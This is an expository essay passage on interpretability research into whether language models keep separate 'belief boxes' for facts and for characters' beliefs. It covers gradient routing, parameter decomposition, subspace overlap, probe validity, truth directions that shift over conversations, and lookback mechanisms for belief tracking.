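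One of their comparisons is close to what Anna's case requires, because it keeps the story the same and changes only the question. In the story, Nora means to offer Ben half of her 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into one euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The model has to say either what Ben believes about Nora or how much money he ends up with. Zeroing the units that respond more to the belief question did hurt theory-of-mind performance more than zeroing the control units. But it also lowered scores on basic grammar and inference, so these units aren't used only for beliefs either.

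### Networks trained to have a separate region

Gradient routing provides examples of how a genuine component behaves under ablation, which makes these mixed results easier to interpret. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* as a way to decide in advance which part of a network learns from which data.

Ordinary training calculates how the error on each example would change with each number in the network, working backwards from the output. It then adjusts the weights accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies the signals on this backward pass by a mask. If D(v) is the signal that reaches a unit v, then

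D(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers the units u that v feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 for some examples stops them from teaching anything through that connection. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still helps to produce the answer, but only the chosen region learns from it.

In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that kept the code sparse. A new decoder trained on the second half alone could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blur every time. The task did not require this split, since a network trained only on 0 to 4 can also reconstruct 5 to 9 quite well. The two groups are made of similar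 strokes, and ordinary training lets the same features serve both. There is no obvious reason why it would not also let facts and attributed beliefs share features.

Components separate less cleanly in language models. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the units raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 1.69 on specialist biology text and by 1.94 on general text, because the rest of the network had come to rely on them for other purposes. After a little training on general text and then on two biology examples, the increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text. The units did contain something specific to biology, but this became visible only after the retraining had repaired the rest of the model.

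In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved weights. For a quarter of the English text, they switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learnt to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole network. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed most of the model's Spanish and left its English largely intact.

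They also measured how much Spanish got into the rest of the network when some of it had no label:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

Leakage is the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinarily trained model the same error as the model with the region removed, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in that model's training. In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the region was removed, its error matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. In the largest model used for this test, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when 40% of the Spanish had no label. Leakage was higher in smaller models. This kind of leakage concerns where in the network something is learned and isn't a failure of quarantine.

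Leakage is so low because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish well, they also reduce the error on unlabelled Spanish, so less error remains to train the other weights on it. Consistent with this, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights.

In their other test, they removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge to normal took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had first learnt biology and then had it suppressed by a standard method needed only 13 million. Their method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. Other methods from 2025 confine memorised examples to part of the feed-forward layers, or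 move unwanted knowledge into neurons added after training.

A region like this passes the tests that the theory-of-mind components failed. Removing it takes away the intended ability and little else, and the ability returns slowly. However, these language models are small, and the experiments measure prediction error rather than answers to questions.

The regions also sort knowledge by subject rather than by attitude. A biology region would hold both what the model treats as true about animals and what it has read about Aristotle's opinions of them. Gradient routing can also separate behaviors, as when Cloud and colleagues used it to give a simple grid-world agent separate modules for seeking two kinds of target. Someone could try routing text about mistaken characters to one region and plain statements of fact to another. But Anna's belief arrives in the prompt, so the first region couldn't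 store it in advance and would have to contain the mechanisms for working out and reporting what characters believe. Shilov and colleagues expect a related limit on their method, because a user can supply the missing biology in the prompt.

### Components that cross architectural boundaries

Searching head by head or neuron by neuron assumes that a network's functions follow the divisions its designers drew. A belief component might instead be spread across small parts of twenty heads, with the rest of each head doing something else. Disabling whole heads would then damage both boxes and make them look inseparable.

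Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights up without using these divisions. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where each piece c reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. An extra term covers whatever the pieces leave out, so that everything adds up to the original weights.

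Many sets of pieces would satisfy that equation, so the method also requires that as few pieces as possible be necessary for the model's output on any given text. Switching off the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should make little difference. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations that disrupt the output most, so a necessary piece is less likely to look unnecessary.

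They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. One piece, for example, responds to some forms of the verb "to be" and works with another to detect phrases such as "it is". The team also used the pieces to edit by hand part of how the model predicts emotions. Given Hase and colleagues' results, a successful edit is weak evidence of location, but the ablation requirement is a more direct test of whether the model needs a piece.

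If the decomposition is right, only some of a network's learnt mechanisms are active on a given text, even when the active and inactive ones occupy the same matrix. This bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that in a distributed network there is no fact about which stored belief was active. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular in this sense, and they acknowledge that one may doubt whether such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

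To look for a belief box, a researcher could use many stories to list the components a model needs to answer questions about Anna and those it needs to answer questions about the cup. Both lists would include components that handle names and colours. The candidates would be the components on only one list, and the researcher could disable each group in turn to see whether one answer fails while the other stays correct. But a four-layer model probably can't follow Anna's story reliably, so the method would first have to work on much larger models.

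## Boxes as separate subspaces when features overlap

Two boxes could share the same heads and neurons and still occupy separate subspaces of the residual stream. But a network has far fewer perpendicular directions than things to represent, so the boxes may overlap with each other and with everything else in the stream.

### How much two subspaces overlap

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Superposition avoids this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and high-dimensional spaces contain a great many of those. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 0.016. Even among 100,000 random directions, hardly any pair would overlap by more than 0.1. The cost is interference. If m unrelated features are active at once, each with strength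 1, then reading one further direction picks up a stray signal of typical size

√(m/d)

This is 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000, so superposition works well only if each text activates a small share of the features.

With one set of directions for each box, the activation at some position late in Anna's story would be

x = U₁c₁ + U₂c₂ + everything else

The k columns of U₁ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the box for facts, and c₁ is a list of k numbers that encodes what is in it, such as the red cup. U₂ and c₂ play the same part for Anna's beliefs. A later layer can read the facts by projecting x onto the first subspace. Leaving out the rest of the stream, it gets

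U₁ᵀx = c₁ + U₁ᵀU₂c₂

The last term is the part of Anna's belief that appears in the reading of the facts. It is zero for every possible belief only if the two subspaces are orthogonal.

Random subspaces give a useful baseline. A unit vector's squared length adds up to 1 over any d perpendicular directions. If a subspace points in random directions, each of its k directions receives 1/d of that squared length on average, so the whole subspace receives k/d. The typical stray amplitude is the square root of this. For d = 4,096:

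| Dimensions per box (k) | Stray share of squared length (k/d) | Stray amplitude | Boxes that would fit at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 512 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 64 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |

Training could separate the boxes better than chance by making them orthogonal, but only if the residual stream has enough dimensions. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a novel's forty characters would fit if each had a box of 64 dimensions. If each box took 1,024, the facts and three characters would fill the stream and leave no dimensions for grammar. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and it decreases as the boxes hold more.

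The amplitudes in the table are for the whole box, so they matter most to a researcher who replaces an entire subspace or to a layer that copies one. A layer that reads only the direction for "red" picks up about 0.016 of a unit vector from the other box, regardless of k. Interference for that layer grows with the number of contents Anna's box holds at once, following the same √(m/d) rule as before.

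Overlap also doesn't make mixing unavoidable, because a later layer can correct for it. Suppose x = αu + βv, where u and v are unit vectors with dot product ρ. Reading x along u gives α + ρβ, which mixes the two. But the vector

w = (u − ρv) / (1 − ρ²)

gives w · x = α exactly. The price is that w is longer than u, so it amplifies any other noise in the stream, by 15% when ρ = 0.5 and by a factor of 2.3 when ρ = 0.9. A linear probe learns this kind of correction from its training examples. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether two boxes are at right angles, only that they aren't so close together that noise drowns the difference.

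Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, measured the overlap between two subspaces using a version of Anna's story. They searched for the eight-dimensional subspace that controls the model's answer when the text states Anna's belief, and for another that controls it when the model has to infer her belief from what she saw. The standard measure of overlap is a list of cosines, ordered from the best-aligned pair of directions in the two subspaces to the worst. The top three cosines were between 0.53 and 0.59, and the rest were below 0.1. For random subspaces of this size in 4,096 dimensions, the largest would be about 0.09, so the two subspaces share roughly three dimensions and are otherwise no closer than chance. Both subspaces are for beliefs attributed to Anna. For her belief and the facts, Steele and colleagues conclude that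 the colours share one subspace and that the model separates them by routing. If so, the two-subspace model is wrong for this task.

### What a successful probe is worth

It is easy to find a direction that separates two sets of activations. Put n activations into the rows of a table X and choose any labels y. If n is at most d and no row is a combination of the others, the equation

Xw = y

always has a solution. Someone could label 4,000 stories by tossing a coin, and some direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would still classify every one of them correctly. Even with twice as many stories as dimensions, a linear boundary exists for half of all possible labellings. A probe's accuracy on its own training data is therefore worth very little.

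Testing on new stories removes this problem, since a direction fitted to coin tosses will get about half of the new ones right. It doesn't remove cues that really do correlate with the label, and different cues need different controls.

One control tests whether probe results depend on the language model's training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports an experiment that gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and then used four types of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. With the trained weights, it was 1.0 for all four. The probes therefore needed more than the words alone to make the distinction, although a trained network also encodes many other properties that a random one doesn't.

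Another control limits what the probe can learn. Bortoletto and colleagues, whose probes for characters' beliefs had up to 16,385 parameters, first reduced the activations to their few directions of greatest variation. The probes kept most of their accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the model has. The researchers also retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. This second check is weak because shuffled labels contain nothing that could carry over to new stories, so almost any probe would fail. A more demanding control would assign each character's name an arbitrary label and keep it the same in the test stories.

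The most informative controls test the intended label against a specific rival. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this, although its "belief states" are probabilities over the hidden states of a random process that generates the text. It compares how well linear probes recovered the belief states with how well they should do if the model represented only next-token probabilities. Across 40 processes, the extra information the probes found tracked the extra information that theory predicts. For one process, belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart.

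Anna's story has the same problem. If the text stops at "Anna thinks the cup is", Anna's belief and the correct next word are both "blue", so a probe can't distinguish them. A researcher would have to probe where the two differ, such as partway through a question about the saucer.

### Separate readings for a character and an observer

The best-known attempt to read two believers' views from one network is the Mistral-7B experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024). The models are old by now, but later work reused the design. In a typical story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The model then reads a statement about what is in the pitcher, and the probes classify the activations at the last token.

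| Story | Statement | True according to Noor | True according to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains oat milk | yes | no |

The last column depends only on which milk the statement names. A probe could match the observer perfectly by detecting whether the statement names what the swap introduced, without detecting truth. This may be why observer probes do so well. When Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, reading the residual stream instead of single heads, observer accuracy approached 100% within the first layers. It reached 95% even in a Pythia model with only 70 million weights. A network that small is unlikely to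 have a developed view of what is true in the story, so a high observer score is poor evidence of a box for the model's own beliefs.

Noor's column is harder to match because it depends on the combination of which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe can't compute this combination from the two features alone. If the network represented only those features, and the four cases were equally common, the best linear boundary would get three out of four right. Zhu and colleagues found heads with accuracy above 80%, which exceeds that limit, though not by a wide margin. This suggests that the network has already computed whether the statement fits Noor's view.

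In the follow-up, probes for the character's belief became accurate only in the middle layers, and larger models generally did better. Accuracy reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in the similarly sized Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less data. Further training on instructions and human feedback raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight Llama but made little difference in the largest Llama. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, a 2025 study of models that process images and video, also found many attention heads from which a linear probe could read a character's belief, though the study's simple grid world may have made the task easier.

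Neither text experiment shows that Noor's beliefs have their own subspace. The four cases in the table are equally common, so knowing the observer's verdict doesn't help predict hers, and accurate probes for the two verdicts must use different directions. The probes also read a verdict on a statement, whereas the subspace model requires a code for the content itself, such as c₂ for "oat milk". A network could compute both verdicts by looking up a single shared record of the story. Steering tests don't show a separate subspace either. Pushing Mistral's activations along Noor's direction alone did almost nothing, but accuracy on false belief questions rose from 33% to 66% when the direction both raised her verdict and lowered the observer's.

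Bortoletto and colleagues also found the brittleness that the follow-up's title refers to. They altered the prompt in four ways: they added ten random tokens, added an irrelevant statement from another story, specified that the statement concerned the end of the story, or stated Noor's original belief outright. They expected the last two changes to help. Some changes that should not have affected the meaning lowered accuracy. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the observer's view stayed fairly stable, while the character's view was more sensitive. If a fixed subspace held what Noor believes, ten random tokens shouldn't have moved it much. But a probe fitted to one prompt format might also have learned features of that format, so the probe may be partly at fault.

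### When the labels are wrong

Failing to find a subspace is no more conclusive than finding one, as research on the Othello network shows. Li and colleagues, who trained the network, could read the board with non-linear probes but not with linear ones, and concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried again, labelling each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, rather than black, white or empty.

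| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 37% |
| Guessing each square's commonest state at that move | 62% |
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75% |
| Non-linear, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so whether a square is black depends on the combination of whose it is and whether the turn is odd. As in Noor's case, a linear probe can't compute this kind of combination. The network did encode the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece was on each square, which nobody had thought to use. Adding one of the new directions to the activations also changed the network's predicted moves to suit the altered board, which is better evidence for the labels than accuracy alone. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computed legal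 moves before the probes could read the full board correctly, so it doesn't seem to rely on this code for everything.

A search for Anna's box could fail for the same reason. A model might represent the cup's real colour and whether Anna is right about it, rather than the colour she believes it to be. Or it might assign beliefs to whoever the current sentence is about, rather than to Anna by name. A linear probe for "Anna thinks blue" could then do badly even though the model encodes the information simply. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret, because they are evidence only against the labels tried. But a researcher who tries fifty labellings and reports the best one repeats the coin-toss problem on a larger scale, unless those labels also work on new stories.

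Truth probes have a related problem because they usually offer only two labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a two-way probe must label a statement true or false even if the model has no information either way. They collected true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate, then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined them into one classifier. In 16 models, truth and falsehood weren't symmetric along one axis, and "neither" had a distinct signal.

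They criticise two further assumptions that also matter for belief boxes. Researchers usually label statements according to the facts, although the model may never have learnt those facts or may have them wrong. Researchers also tend to read the activation at the last token, although the relevant signal may appear earlier, when the sentence first makes a definite claim. Anna's box would also need a "neither" category, because the story doesn't mention her opinion on most subjects, and a probe with only two categories would assign her an opinion on them anyway.

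### Whether the directions stay put

The subspace model also assumes that U₁ and U₂ stay the same across texts. If the directions changed with every prompt, researchers would have to search for the box each time, and a later layer with fixed weights would have trouble using it.

Truth directions change with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The direction at those depths apparently reflects something like whether the city and the country are associated, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. By the middle layers,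 the probes classified both forms correctly. Earlier work had found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for truth in general and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues think this two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage, because the earlier work used a layer where the two directions happen to be equally strong.

Their result on instructions is more troublesome. They trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions from the two sets were almost at right angles. The difference doesn't seem to be noise. With 1,116 training statements and 4,096 dimensions, many directions would fit either set, but noise wouldn't explain why different wordings of the instruction gave well-aligned directions.

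A single property, measured in one model, can produce two nearly perpendicular directions. A right angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they read different boxes, especially since random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that the direction separating what an era believed from what was false for that era is nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. We would expect this if the model kept Ptolemy's astronomy separate from its own, but also if the two probes had unrelated labels.

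Probes can also fail to transfer to harder versions of a task. A probe trained on statements about whether two listed cities are both in France had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list grew to five cities and the model had to count. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal, but in a different direction.

Adding relevant text to a prompt also turns the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma had four models write both a true and a false completion for each statement, once with supporting or conflicting context and once without. The truth vector for a statement is the difference between the activations in the two cases:

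v = a(true) − a(false)

They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without context. It was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers, and then either levelled off or rose again. It never reached zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learnt in training turned the vector more than context that agreed with it. A story that moved Paris to Italy would contradict training, but the story about Anna's cup doesn't, since no model has learnt the colour of this particular cup. The middle layers look like the best place to search for a stable box, although the vectors still differ there.

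Fiction is a natural test of whether non-factual content disturbs the place where a model keeps the facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared well-known fictional claims, such as one that puts Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, with claims about invented places that no model should have met. They retrained a truth probe with one of these groups relabelled as true. They then counted how many real truths the probe no longer accepted:

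retraction rate = true statements given up / true statements accepted before

In a parallel test of behaviour, researchers put 100 statements from one of the groups in the prompt and asked the model about real facts. Across 21 models, the invented claims generally did more damage than the fictional ones. In the behavioural test, models often gave up more than half of the truths they had accepted.

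The probe result describes the geometry of the statements, since retraining a probe doesn't change the model. It doesn't establish that familiar fiction has its own box and novel nonsense doesn't, though the behavioural result is compatible with that. It may be easy to redraw the probe's boundary to include the fictional claims because they occupy a separate region, or because they lie close to the true statements and so are hardly separated from them.

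The clearest case of a direction that fails to stay put comes from long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on the yes-or-no answers to general questions in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin over a set of questions is

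margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

A positive margin means that the probe tends to score correct answers higher than incorrect ones. The margin became negative when a user declared an "opposite day" on which the model should answer everything wrongly. The probe might just have been detecting the answer expected of the model, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day examples to find a direction that worked in both cases.

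They then replayed conversations in which a model came to claim that it was conscious, or described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of conversation, so on those questions the direction now marked the wrong answers as factual. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-weight one.

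After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun, its factuality readings for questions about the story hardly changed. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name became conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Explicit fiction seems to leave the factuality direction in place, at least in the few cases that Lampinen and colleagues tried, whereas taking part in a conversation as a character can reverse it.

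The reversal may not reflect a change in the model's beliefs. In one script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the margin swung as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues take this to favour role-play over a lasting change in belief. The pattern also looks much like the Othello result. In a network that represents "mine", a direction for "black" would appear to reverse on every turn. Similarly, a direction for "factual" would appear to reverse in a model that represents "what the current speaker holds true". Someone could test this by training a probe on the speaker's position across both sides of many arguments and checking whether one direction works throughout. If it did, the stable box would contain whatever the current speaker holds true. Anna's blue cup would be outside that box while a narrator describes her, but might move into it once the model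 writes her lines in the first person.

A moving direction could still satisfy the structural criterion if someone could predict where it moves. Herrmann and Levinstein allow this for layers, and the same allowance could cover changes in the speaker or the instruction. Researchers now mostly discover that a direction has moved when the probe gives wrong answers to questions they can check. They can check where Anna's cup is because they wrote the story, but they would have no way of noticing a moved direction when probing a model's opinion on a question that nobody has settled.

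## Boxes as tags or as routing over shared content

If a model represents the colour Anna believes an object to be and its real colour in the same directions, location can't distinguish them. The model might attach a tag to each colour, or store both without tags and use attention to retrieve the right one. Psychologists proposed that children use such tags long before anyone looked for them in a neural network.

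### Quotation marks and scope tags

In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) asks why pretending doesn't corrupt children's knowledge of the world. Children begin to pretend in their second year, while they are still learning what things are. If a child pretends that a banana is a telephone, and "this banana is a telephone" goes straight into the child's knowledge of bananas, it should corrupt that knowledge. Leslie explains why it doesn't by proposing decoupling, in which the mind copies an ordinary representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. Someone can truthfully report that Anna said "the cup is blue" when the cup is red, because quoting a claim doesn't commit the speaker to it. Similarly, a child can change the decoupled copy without changing the original.

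The copy also needs a link to a person and an attitude. Leslie (1994) calls the whole structure an M-representation. A child who watches her mother talk to a banana computes

mother PRETENDS (of) the banana (that) "it is a telephone"

For the cup, the representation would be Anna BELIEVES (of) the cup (that) "it is blue". Leslie later points out that the attributed "believes" is then part of the content of the child's own belief. One belief box can therefore hold everything, because the prefix and quotation marks separate what Anna believes from what the child believes about the cup. Nichols and Stich explain the same banana pretence with a separate workspace. Friedman and Leslie (2007) defend the prefix and argue that pretence "eludes purely behavioral description". Someone who lifts a banana to her ear, for example, could be pretending or could have mistaken it for a telephone in the dark.

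Leda Cosmides and John Tooby generalise the idea in "Consider the Source", a chapter of Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000). They propose that the mind attaches scope tags to contents, which specify where, when or for whom each content holds. "The cup is blue" might hold only for Anna, only in a story or only until Tuesday. They call a content architecturally true if the system lets it interact freely with everything else it stores. This defines a belief box functionally, while the tags are a structural proposal about how the mind keeps other contents out. On this account, untagged content counts as true by default, so the belief box needs no tag, and a system that lost the tag on Anna's opinion would treat the opinion as true.

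### Adding a tag to a vector

The simplest tag in a network is a direction that the model adds to the code for a content. If e(blue) is the code for blue and t(Anna) is Anna's tag, then

vector over "blue" = e(blue) + t(Anna)

vector over "red" = e(red) + t(fact)

This works while the two vectors stay at their own positions. But suppose a later layer has to work out whether Anna will be surprised, which depends on both colours. If attention copies both vectors to one position, the result is

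e(blue) + e(red) + t(Anna) + t(fact)

The sum would be the same if Anna believed the cup was red and it was really blue. A probe could find both colours and both tags in this vector, but nothing in the vector shows which colour Anna believes the cup to be. This is the binding problem, and a thought log that only listed active features would have it too.

One way out is to keep the colours at separate token positions for as long as possible. An attention head that needs Anna's colour can compute a query that matches t(Anna) and collect only the information over "blue". If a later position needs both colours, one head can write Anna's colour into one set of directions and another head can write the real colour into a different set. If M₁ and M₂ are the matrices through which these heads write, the position receives

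M₁e(blue) + M₂e(red)

which changes if the colours swap places. The model would then have tags over the story and separate subspaces at the point where it compares the colours, so finding one arrangement doesn't rule out the other.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying codes and tags instead of adding them. His tensor product multiplies each number in the code by each number in the tag. For example, let blue and Anna both be (1, 0), and red and fact both be (0, 1). In each grid below, the rows correspond to blue and red and the columns to Anna and fact.

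| Story | Codes added / tags added | Products added |
|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks blue, really red | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 1 0 / 0 1 |
| Anna thinks red, really blue | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 0 1 / 1 0 |

Addition gives the same result for both stories, but multiplication doesn't. To recover Anna's colour, the network multiplies the grid by her tag:

[e(blue)t(Anna)ᵀ + e(red)t(fact)ᵀ] t(Anna) = e(blue)

This is exact if the tags are perpendicular unit vectors. If their dot product is ρ, the result also contains ρ · e(red), so some of the real colour mixes into the reading of Anna's belief. Tensor products also need many dimensions, m × n for a code of m numbers and a tag of n numbers. With a 100-number code and perpendicular tags, one for the facts and one for each of a novel's forty characters, that is 4,100 dimensions, slightly more than the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has.

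Language models seem to use a solution that needs fewer resources. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", they add one identifier to both "cup" and "blue", and another to both "bowl" and "green". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt discovered these binding identifiers. According to the review in Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the identifiers occupy a small subspace that transfers between tasks. Dai and colleagues then found a subspace that encodes the order in which things appear, and changing activations in that subspace made the model pair an entity with a different attribute.

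These identifiers mark which items go together but carry no other information about them. "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "Anna painted the cup blue" could pair Anna with blue through the same identifier, so the model would need another way to encode that only the first sentence is about a belief.

### What routing has to go by

In the routing model, the stored colour needs no owner, because the question determines which colour the model fetches. But attention needs some way to tell the colours apart. It computes both the key that it matches against and the value that it collects from the same vector x:

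k = W_K x and v = W_V x

where W_K and W_V are weight matrices. If the vectors over "blue" and "red" differed only in colour, a query about Anna could distinguish them only by where they are in the text. With rotary encoding, position enters the matching step directly and needn't be in x at all, so routing without any marker is possible. For example, a model could attend to the colour word that comes soonest after "Anna". This shortcut fails as soon as the text changes the order of the clauses.

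More flexible retrieval needs an address, meaning something in x that identifies the clause. An address resembles a tag in that a researcher could read it or move it to another content. However, the head can use the address for matching without copying it along with the colour. "Blue" would then arrive at the answer position with no sign that it was Anna's. In a full tag model, the marker stays with the content, so later layers can still check whose colour it is. With an address, keeping the contents separate depends on the head fetching the right colour.

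### How a lookback retrieves a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this kind of retrieval in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, with instructions to answer "unknown" if that character hasn't seen it being filled.

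In a mechanism called a lookback, the model makes two copies of an identifying piece of information. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention carries the payload forward.

The identifying information here is a set of ordering numbers. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, Llama-3-70B appears to answer as follows.

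| Layers | Tokens | What the activations encode |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Whether each is first or second |
| 33–38 | "beer" and "coffee" | The numbers of the drink's character and object, and its own number |
| By 34 | The last token, via the names in the question | "First character, first object" |
| 34–52 | The last token | "First drink" |
| After 56 | The last token | "Beer" |

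The model therefore uses two lookbacks. It first matches the character and object to find the drink's number, then matches that number to find the drink.

The evidence for the intermediate number comes from an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues copied activations between two stories. In the original story, the answer to the question was "coffee", the second drink. The other story had new drinks and listed the characters and objects in reverse order, so the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's activation from the run on the new story into the run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. If the activation copied at those layers had contained a particular drink, the model should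 have answered "tea". It contained "first drink" instead, so the model fetched the first drink of the original story, which was beer.

They tested the addresses by swapping the activations at the two drinks with those from a story with the sentences in reverse order. The words stayed the same, but between layers 33 and 38 the swap made the model answer with the other drink. In another experiment, they changed the ordering numbers on the characters and objects, which altered the answer only when they stopped the change from reaching the drinks. Otherwise both copies of the number changed and still matched, as expected if the copies have a common source.

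Visibility adds another lookback. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should also know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model forms an identifier over the sentence about who can see whom and later copies it to the question tokens. Replacing the activations over the visibility sentence changed Bob's answer from "unknown" to "coffee" at layers 10 to 23. Replacing the activations over the question and answer had this effect only after layer 31. Between these layers, only replacing both changed the answer this way. This fits the lookback account, because changing only one copy would leave the pointer and the address mismatched.

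In this step, the model probably retrieves Carla's ordering number, which would let a question about Bob match the address on "coffee". The experiments couldn't settle this because each story had only two characters. If the model does retrieve that number, it works out what Bob believes when the question comes, from a single record of who did what, rather than putting "coffee" into a store for Bob when he sees Carla pour it.

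However, these stories test ignorance better than they test false belief. Each container gets only one drink, so whatever Bob believes about it is also true. The mechanism connects a person and an object to a content, but it doesn't have to separate a belief from a conflicting fact. BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, does include mistaken characters, and Prakash and colleagues found similar ordering numbers and lookbacks there. But they call this evidence preliminary. The subspaces for the same kind of information also differed considerably between the two sets of stories, so the algorithm seems more general than the directions that implement it.

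### One slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues used a conflict like the one in Anna's story, but put the believed and real colours in random order, so that always giving the last colour mentioned would be right only half the time. The prompt then continued with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Their main experiments used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2). These models needed four worked examples first, with different wording so that they couldn't simply imitate the form of the answer.

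The interventions rely on distributed alignment search, which finds a small subspace by training. The language model stays fixed while the method adjusts a matrix R, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and performs the swap

x′ = x + RRᵀ(x_donor − x)

where x_donor is the activation from another text, the donor. Training continues until the swap moves the model's answer to the desired one. The researchers then test the subspace on new items and against random subspaces of the same size.

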